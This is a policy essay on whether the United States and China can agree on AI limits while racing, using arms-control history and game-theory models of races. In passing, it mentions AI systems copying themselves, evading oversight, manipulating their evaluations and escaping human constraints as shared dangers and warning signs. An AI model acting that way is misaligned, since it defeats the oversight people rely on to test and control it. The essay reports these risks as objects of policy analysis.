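# Fatalism versus diplomacy: can the United States and China negotiate over AI while racing to build it?

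## The dispute and what would count as an agreement

The United States and China are home to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence models at any given time. Each government wants its own companies to win, but officials on both sides have also talked about shared risks, such as AI systems that escape human control or help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Whether rivals can limit something they are racing to build is an old question in international politics. It became pressing for AI in 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September.

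OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known American developers, and their Chinese rivals include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In March, The Wire China's *The Sino-U.S. AI Race* (2026) scored the two countries on power generation, data centres, semiconductors, model capability, popularity with users and revenue, and put the United States ahead on at least four of the six. China was far ahead on power, adding twice Germany's total generating capacity each year. But it has much less compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) estimated China's compute at one-seventh of America's.

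American and Chinese models are closer than that ratio suggests. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, described the shock in Silicon Valley after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) not far behind the American frontier. Some in Washington suspect that Chinese firms got there partly by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The frontier also moves within months. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser (Dodge and Hochberg, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026). By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a worldwide slowdown, an idea Trump rejected.

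### What arms control means

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the classic definition of arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that serves to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to lower the political and economic cost of preparing for it. The definition assumes the parties are potential enemies, so hostility alone cannot rule out an agreement. None of the three aims requires fewer weapons, so a deal that left both arsenals the same size would still count if it made war less likely. Schelling and Halperin also included informal understandings in which each side holds back for as long as the other does.

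That definition is broad enough to include a telephone line between two capitals. Arms control usually has a narrower meaning: any agreement between potential enemies that limits weapons or their use, whether or not it reduces their number. This narrower definition excludes the telephone line, which is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without restricting what either side may build.

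AI fits the narrower sense awkwardly, because its civilian and military uses run on the same chips and often on the same model. Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and the physicist Michael Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. This is a good objection to a treaty modelled on missile counts, but a weaker one to an agreement about particular steps in development, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without supervision. Most current proposals are of the second kind.

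### Five kinds of agreement

People who argue about "a deal with China" often mean very different things. It helps to sort the options by how much each government would have to give up.

Talks are the least demanding option. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiation or any discussion of export controls. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", a programme he also presents as modest.

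Confidence-building measures require little of each side, such as sharing some information or answering a call. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the September summit ended with a promise to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other of AI incidents. Such measures can easily fail. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried the crisis line that the two militaries had set up for such moments, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

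Limits on use forbid certain acts but leave both sides free to build whatever they like. In 2024 the two governments declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, which rules out one use of AI without restricting which models either side can build. In 2015 they promised not to hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent.

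Limits on building AI would apply to work inside the laboratory. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum et al., 2026), a set of comments by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, Emily Otto proposes forbidding any American lab to fully automate its research and development. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. The two positions are close enough that one could imagine a shared rule, though neither person was drafting a treaty clause.

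Under a verified pause, the most demanding kind of agreement, each side would stop a whole class of development and let the other confirm that it had. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposed that Washington and Beijing lead a group of states that would cap the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications in use. Verification is central to their plan because they assume no trust. Kimmel mentions another scheme, which he or she calls "wide-eyed": Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their compute and pause training by 2029.

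The claim that no treaty is possible can therefore be true of a verified pause but false of a limit on use. Kevin Allison's contribution to the CEPA collection shows how easy it is to confuse different kinds of agreement. It appears under a heading that there is no realistic path to an AI agreement, but in the first sentence he allows that the summit might produce a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. These statements are consistent because by "agreement" he means a signed document that would change what the two countries do, which excludes a hotline. A reader who saw only the heading would think he was making a much stronger claim.

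### The fatalist argument

Fatalism is the view that the United States and China cannot reach an agreement on AI, so trying is pointless. *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a former Trump administration official who told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI," and doubted that there ever would be.

The Economist reached a similar verdict on the September summit but argued it more carefully. It quoted the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a deal would fit on one page, and answered "If only." The two countries had held no official AI talks since 2024, though American officials had hoped for at least one dedicated round before Xi's visit. Veterans of the earlier talks complained that Chinese delegates arrived with prepared talking points and no authority to bargain. They also complained that several Chinese agencies share responsibility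 for AI, so Washington cannot easily tell whom to negotiate with.

Dodge and Hochberg make the most complete case. They put the likelihood that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero", and they conclude that the United States should deny China chips and know-how while building as fast as it can. (That phrase, like their argument about inspection, comes from a section that the AI model Claude largely wrote and the two authors edited, as they disclose at the end.)

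Put together, the fatalist case rests on six premises.

1. Each side gains by racing. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September. *MAD problem*, an Economist article from May, reported a theory popular among some American technologists, that the first country with a self-improving model could gain an enormous strategic advantage.
2. Neither side can trust the other. In the weeks before the summit, American security agencies accused Chinese labs of systematically extracting data from American ones, and Chinese state media called Amodei's slowdown a ploy to hold China back.
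3. Nobody can check what the other side does with AI. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, Dodge and Hochberg point out, and an inspector would find nothing in the building that had changed.
4. Cheating would win before anyone could answer. If a model can speed up the building of its own successor, a state that resumed work in secret might be out of reach by the time its rival noticed.
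5. The leader will not stop. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead. On superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, he wrote before the summit that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same, in a statement carried by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).
6. Violators go unpunished. Dodge and Hochberg's main example is Germany after the First World War: the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was breaking it and lacked the will to respond. They say the Soviet Union's record was little better.

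The gains from racing and the leader's refusal to stop are reasons the two governments would never sign an agreement. The other premises are reasons a signed agreement would collapse, and they depend on each other. Distrust matters far less if each side can see what the other is doing, but seeing a violation helps only if there is still time to respond and the will to do it. A critic can therefore accept that the governments distrust each other, provided the critic can show that violations would be detected early enough and have real consequences. The critic would still have to show that both governments want to stop.

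The premises also weigh differently on different agreements, as the table sets out.

| Kind of agreement | What each state gives up | Premises that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials' time and some candour | None directly, though a political crisis can end them |
| Confidence-building measures | Some information about incidents | Distrust, if it keeps either side from sharing or from answering |
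| Limits on use | Certain acts, such as handing a nuclear launch decision to AI | Distrust, the difficulty of checking, unpunished violations |
| Limits on building | Certain development steps, even profitable ones | All six |
| Verified pauses | A whole class of development, and some secrecy | All six, with the most at stake in each |

Fatalists disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing strongly favors AI arms control because it is behind and plans to cheat while Americans obey the rules. The Economist reported nearly the reverse, that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it sees itself as lagging, and that it fears safety talks are a pretext for preserving the American lead. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Dodge and Hochberg are mostly describing China's proposals for a multilateral body and The Economist was describing talks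 with Washington. But a China eager for a treaty it can break calls for a different response from one that refuses to negotiate.

### The case for trying

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts the premise of her title. She argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too, but that this confidence does not have to come from trust. In her view, the two governments can disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI as long as they agree on a short list of catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone build a biological weapon.

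Wagman proposes negotiating when to slow down, rather than the general pace of development. The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs: a jump in how much AI research AI systems do on their own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual rise in chip use. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and have serious enough consequences, to make compliance the better choice. In the table's terms, this is a conditional version of a verified pause, so it has to survive all six premises. The warning signs may be the hardest part. An outsider might notice a surge in chip use, but would need access to a rival's lab, or an honest report from it, to learn that its models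 have begun to manipulate their tests.

The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, asks for much less. "Trust is unrealistic, but mutual visibility can be achieved," she writes. The talks would succeed if each side learned enough about the other's fears and precautions that suspicion was no longer an excuse for recklessness. She does not want a sweeping accord, so she could accept most of what the fatalists believe about treaties and still want the talks, which she would keep apart from tariffs and chip sales. Visibility is still limited. She cites a count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any model in the past year.

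Altman's one-page deal belongs near the top of the ladder, though it sounds simple. In an interview reported in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026), he outlined two parts. The first is a set of rules on development, testing and the monitoring of alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend), which a developer would have to meet before going further. The second is oversight, by both countries or an international body, to make sure that neither country breaks the rules or gets far ahead. He thought a ban on self-improving AI would probably not be enough on its own. The rules might well fit on a page, but the fatalists' objections about checking, timing and punishment all apply to the oversight, and the interview did not go into how that would work. Altman also runs one of the leading companies, and Wagman grants that it is fair to ask whether such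 a company's safety worries serve its competitive interests.

Others argue from precedent or shared danger. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, bases its case on rival powers having contained nuclear and cyber threats before. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to discuss the loss of human control over frontier models, but admitted that the effort might look foolish given how little trust there is. In an interview for CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin challenged the premise about racing, calling the belief that China will press on if America slows down one of the biggest misunderstandings in the field.

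### Fatalism and pessimism

Pessimism is the weaker view that a deal is unlikely. Much of the gloomy commentary of 2026 is pessimism rather than fatalism. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks possible. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments, but he expects that the risks will require cooperation in the long run (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*). The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues, "Don't count them out either."

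Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. That difference is notable, though the thirteen respondents were a small sample drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term but sharing information is achievable.

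The 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons disproves the strictest form of fatalism, which holds that no AI agreement of any kind is possible. But this shows little, because the declaration required neither side to give up anything it wanted, and neither has an obvious way to check the other's compliance. The serious version of fatalism concerns limits on building AI and verified pauses, and no agreement exists on either.

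The two views lead to different policies. If a deal is impossible, negotiating is a waste of time or worse, and Dodge and Hochberg's advice to race and to deny China chips makes sense. If a deal is merely unlikely, it can still be worth pursuing because of the harm it would prevent, and worth preparing for because the odds can change. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Economist that he was not optimistic about anything beyond a statement of principles. He said that more "might also need some accident or crisis", whereas a fatalist would have to hold that even a crisis would not be enough.

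The September summit did not settle the dispute. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) described it as a missed opportunity, possibly a fatal one, in which both governments and the AI industry preferred ceremony to action. In the view of the former official who spoke to Politico, there had been no opportunity to miss. Prescott and the former official would both have predicted a summit without a deal, because the president had announced beforehand that he did not want one.

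## When rivals would both rather stop racing

Fatalists start from the claim that each side gains by racing. That could mean that a government would race even if it knew its rival had stopped, or that it races only because it expects its rival to. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the first case, and the stag hunt is the standard model of the second. Both come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

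### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each government must choose whether to race ahead with some dangerous kind of AI development or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state scores 5 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
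|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so Washington does not need to guess what Beijing will do. Beijing reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

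A promise beforehand does not help, because each side does better by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it. Better understanding does not help either, because these two governments already understand each other perfectly. If AI were like this, and the governments chose only once, the fatalists would be right.

### What repetition changes

Governments usually face such choices repeatedly, so each can promise to hold back as long as the other does and threaten to race forever after the first violation. Whether that threat deters cheating depends on how much the states care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

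Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheater gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that the victim notices after one round. If cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheater collects 5 three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, or a discount factor of at least about 0.79. If cheating goes unseen for twelve rounds, the minimum rises to about 0.94. An equally patient state might therefore keep an agreement under good monitoring but break it under poor monitoring.

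Two things could prevent this kind of restraint in AI. The first is a known endpoint. If both governments knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in it, since no punishment could follow. Both would then race in the last round whatever happened in the one before, so they would have no reason to hold back in that earlier round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Officials who expect a date after which nothing else will matter are in roughly this position.

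A permanent advantage would also undermine restraint. If cheating once gave the cheater 5 in that round and every later one, its total would be 5/(1 − δ), which is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from mutual restraint at any discount factor δ. Repetition supports restraint only if the other side can still take away the cheater's gain.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt goes back to a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. A share of the stag is better than a hare, so nobody wants to leave unless he thinks someone else will.

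For an AI race, let joint restraint be worth 4, racing alone 3, a joint race 2, and being left behind 0.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is now worse than joint restraint, perhaps because the lone racer has to fund the race and could lose control of the AI it builds. Each government's best outcome is for both to stop, but each will race if it expects the other to.

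Let p be the probability a government gives to its rival holding back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is only a little more likely than not to hold back should still race, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

Early warning lowers that bar. Suppose satellites or inspectors give the government time to catch up, so that being left behind scores 1 instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. The bar falls to 1/2 even though the rival is no more trustworthy, because misjudging it now does less harm.

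Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and each government chooses a long-run policy of either always racing or holding back until it sees the other racing. Averaged over time, two conditional restrainers score 3 each and two racers score 1 each. When a racer meets a restrainer who notices after one round, the racer averages 1.8 and the restrainer 0.8. Restraint is then the best response to restraint, as in a stag hunt, and a government should try it if it sees more than a one-in-seven chance that the other will do the same. If detection takes three rounds, the racer averages 2.95 and the restrainer 0.51, and a government would need to see a chance of about 91% before trying restraint.

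Even if AI is a prisoner's dilemma in any single round, fast detection of cheating can make restraint worthwhile for each country, as long as it expects the other to hold back too. But if both expect a race, neither has reason to stop. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI pause and also finds that mutual restraint can leave both countries better off, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

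### When going faster means being less careful

In these games a state either races or stops. Real developers also choose how carefully to race, and two formal models cover that choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

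A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win but also makes winning more dangerous, and each team stops cutting where the two effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

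The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger falls when there is less enmity. It also falls when μ is higher, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the top row becomes 80%. The real race is among several companies in each country, and a deal between the two governments would not by itself reduce their number.

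Surprisingly, knowledge can be harmful. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader gambles whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the enmity between teams, as the last two rows show.

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to a race between two states. The chance of winning then depends on the gap between their scores and on a number, m, that measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

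More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, and the dangerous effect is stronger when small leads decide the race. In their main simulation, with high enmity, openness switches from reducing danger to increasing it at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

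They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented a dangerous build-up. Openness had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The two programmes were close, and Washington sped up. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they were picked to fit the model, so they are weak evidence that it usually does.

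Emery-Xu and colleagues associated high decisiveness with the late stages of a race, when researchers know what to build and expect to build it soon. They thought AI had not reached that stage, and cited a survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at every job by 2060. Progress since then has been much faster than that survey implied, and Chinese models are close behind American ones. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous when a race is decisive and the rivals are close.

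This is awkward for anyone who, like Thorbecke, wants the two countries to show each other more. But in both models the states learn how capable their rivals are, whereas the proposals for talks are mostly about precautions and accidents. The models also leave out agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, information has another use, because each side can make its own behaviour depend on what it sees the other do. Restraint survives this way in the repeated game. So openness about capabilities could be risky before the two countries reach a deal, but necessary once they have one.

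They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take less care, since each side's caution slows only itself but makes both safer. This version fits AI better because Chinese and American labs are both running powerful models now, and either could have an accident before anyone wins.

A more basic objection is that being careful may not slow development much. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work has a negligible effect on the race, so small that even its direction is uncertain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to a high μ, and the pressure to skimp on safety mostly disappears. But the argument is about ordinary safety work. A pause slows development by definition, so it still trades speed for safety.

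Dodge and Hochberg advise denying China chips, but it is also unclear whether a wider American lead would make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when a lagging state would deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. The lagging state waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. So if the United States and China are bitter rivals, cutting off chips might make China more reckless.

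### A prize for the winner or a danger to both

Whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on what happens to a state that races alone. If it gains a lasting strategic advantage, as some American technologists believe, it does better by racing alone than if both countries hold back. If it may lose control of its own AI systems, racing alone is worth less, and so is every other outcome in which either country races.

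The prisoner's dilemma numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a lone racer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Nicolas Miailhe, co-lead of AI Safety Connect, used that figure in 张's (2026) interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, and attributed it to AI pioneers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If a government thinks a disaster would be no worse than being left behind, it scores the disaster as 0. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, still better than the 3 from joint restraint. If the government thinks a disaster would be far worse and scores it as −20, racing alone is worth 4 − 4 = 0, and it would much prefer that both stop. Racing alone and joint restraint are worth the same when the disaster is scored as −5.

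Two governments could agree that the danger is 20% and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how bad losing would be. Someone who says that losing to China, or to America, would be as bad as extinction is choosing the first set of numbers. Even with the second set, each side may race if it expects the other to, as long as a second racer adds little to the danger. Fear of an accident can improve the situation by turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but it doesn't ensure that either will.

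Governments must also fear that their own labs could lose control of AI, not just their rivals' labs, before restraint becomes attractive. The full headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem. A government that worries mainly about its rival's carelessness has a reason to want the rival to stop, but also a reason to build advanced AI first.

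### How Beijing and Washington rate the danger

The strongest Chinese statement so far appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance), by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", it says, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that no single country can handle such risks alone. The situation the essay describes is close to a stag hunt, in which a danger to everyone makes joint restraint better than winning.

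The warning about survival takes up one sentence of a long essay, which also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. But the journal's website, 求是网, republished the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors were evidently comfortable with it. According to *Trump on superintelligence* by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan, the proponent of "AI safety in parallel", called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of progress.

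Qing Yuan's recommendations are much milder than the warning. The essay asks for safety red lines and human control, but not for slower development. It blames certain countries for eroding trust through export controls and exclusive clubs, and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that ranked extinction among its main concerns would probably not start there, though one that expected Washington to refuse anything harder might.

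The essay is consistent with other official statements. Miailhe said that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September, lists loss of control as a risk. At the White House that month, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Before the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponization and runaway AI as two risks that needed the presidents' attention. Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, cites Bessent's remarks in a Townhall opinion article, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. After meeting Communist Party advisers and the heads of Chinese labs, Beall concluded that many of them understood that an AI threat from a Chinese company would also endanger Beijing. He argues that a shared threat can support coordination without any trust, and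 that America should keep competing as hard as it can on everything else.

Trump's position is less clear. His pre-summit remark about leaving superintelligence "exactly where it is" sounds like a judgment about a particular danger. But The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports that he had recently renamed artificial intelligence "superintelligence" at the United Nations, so he may have meant only that he wanted no new limits on AI. When he and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, he rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and jacquesthibs also quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super."

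Both governments have acknowledged that AI could escape control. Neither has said that it would give up a lead to prevent this, and the payoffs depend on how each weighs the lead against that risk. A state that planned to exploit its rival's restraint would also have good reason to sound worried, so each side needs more than speeches to judge what the other intends.

### Are they running the same race?

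Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, doubts that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. In an interview for The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), recorded around the May summit, he said that American companies are chasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly anything a person can do at a computer. China, he said, is racing to build good models, but also to make them cheap, get them to as many people as possible, and put them into robots and everyday services. He thinks that some Chinese founders believe in superintelligence but that the leadership in Beijing does not.

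Chan's best evidence is that Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips because it did not want to depend on American suppliers. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell them to China. They were better than what China could previously buy, and Chinese AI companies wanted them badly. Chan argued that a government racing to build AGI would have bought as many as it could while sales were still allowed. He also doubts that China could hide a huge AGI project, because of the computing power and electricity it would need.

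If Chan is right, Americans are partly racing against an imagined rival, and China is less tempted to race alone than they think. That makes restraint on superintelligence look easier. But a government that does not expect superintelligence also has little reason to fear it, and may see no point in accepting foreign inspectors to prevent it. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether this made Beijing less interested in negotiating. Chan said the difficulty was mainly that trust is very low and both sides are unwilling to accept intrusive monitoring.

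Chan's picture may also be getting out of date. By November, according to jacquesthibs, Chinese lab leaders were talking openly about models that improve themselves, and one lab, Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Chan distinguishes the companies from the state, but he also says the party-state sets the industry's direction. If Beijing comes to share its labs' ambitions, it may both take the danger more seriously and want the technology more, which would pull its policy in opposite directions.

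Chan worries more about cyberattacks and biological weapons than about a takeover by superintelligence, and he thinks the case for talking depends on who the attacker is. If Washington cares only about Chinese hacking, both sides want the capability for themselves, and there is little to discuss. But a rogue AI agent, or a terrorist group that combines American and Chinese models to hide where an attack came from, would threaten both countries. The two governments can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over one use of AI and a stag hunt over another, even when the same model is capable of both uses.

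## How enemies deal with distrust

Even if both governments would rather stop a dangerous kind of AI development, each has to judge whether the other will stop too. In the stag hunt above, holding back made sense for a government only if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Few officials in Washington or Beijing seem anywhere near that confident. Fatalists conclude that a serious agreement would have to wait until the two countries became friends. The history of arms control partly supports them, but it also includes many agreements between states that remained enemies.

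### Why distrust might be fatal

The best general case for fatalism is about nuclear weapons. It comes from David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official who now works at the National Institute for Public Policy, as Michaela Dodge does. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that distrust between the great powers comes from conflicting aims, not from a misunderstanding that diplomats could clear up. He thinks the United States wants stability, with states settling disputes through law and institutions instead of force, while China and Russia want to replace that order with one that the United States does not dominate. Because their military build-ups serve this aim, he argues, neither country will trade its build-up for a stability it doesn't want.

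Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States and Britain could easily agree to limit the weapons each might use against the other, but neither has a reason to. The United States has strong reasons to want limits on Chinese weapons, but its aims conflict with China's. Trachtenberg also quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that countries are armed because they mistrust each other, not the other way round. If Reagan was right, a treaty on weapons does not address the mistrust that led countries to arm.

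Trachtenberg's main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against missiles. American officials hoped that Moscow would see no need for a huge offensive force if America was undefended. Instead, the largest Soviet build-up of missiles designed to destroy American weapons came after the treaty. In a longer version of the article, Trachtenberg applies the lesson to a proposal by Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty with Russia. She suggests parallel talks that would keep numerical limits with Russia and seek predictability with China. Trachtenberg replies that predictability does not appeal to a government that is building up its forces to change the balance of power. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) extends the argument to a century of agreements.

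Other evidence supports Gray's paradox. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the American defence think tank CSBA, observes that Washington and Moscow found it relatively easy to cap and cut their strategic forces once the Soviet collapse had ended their ideological conflict. Arms control suffered when relations soured again.

But Trachtenberg's evidence does not show that agreement between rivals is impossible. By his own account, the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty while seeking unilateral advantage. He claims that agreements with adversaries are either impossible to conclude or unlikely to benefit the United States, but his Cold War examples bear only on the second claim, which has long been disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2018) notes that some people think treaties restrain American forces more than hostile ones, while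 many analysts value them for limiting forces and guarding against surprise. The Soviet Union built a great many missiles after the ABM Treaty, but it might have built even more if it had also needed to overwhelm American defences.

Rivals can also share a particular interest without wanting the same kind of world. Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, that states need to judge that the other side sees some benefit in cooperating, but often negotiate without trusting it to comply. Even if China hoped to displace the United States, it would have to survive to benefit from doing so. Trachtenberg's argument is therefore strong against limits on whatever Beijing thinks will help it catch up, such as computing power or military AI, but weaker against limits on AI that could escape everyone's control.

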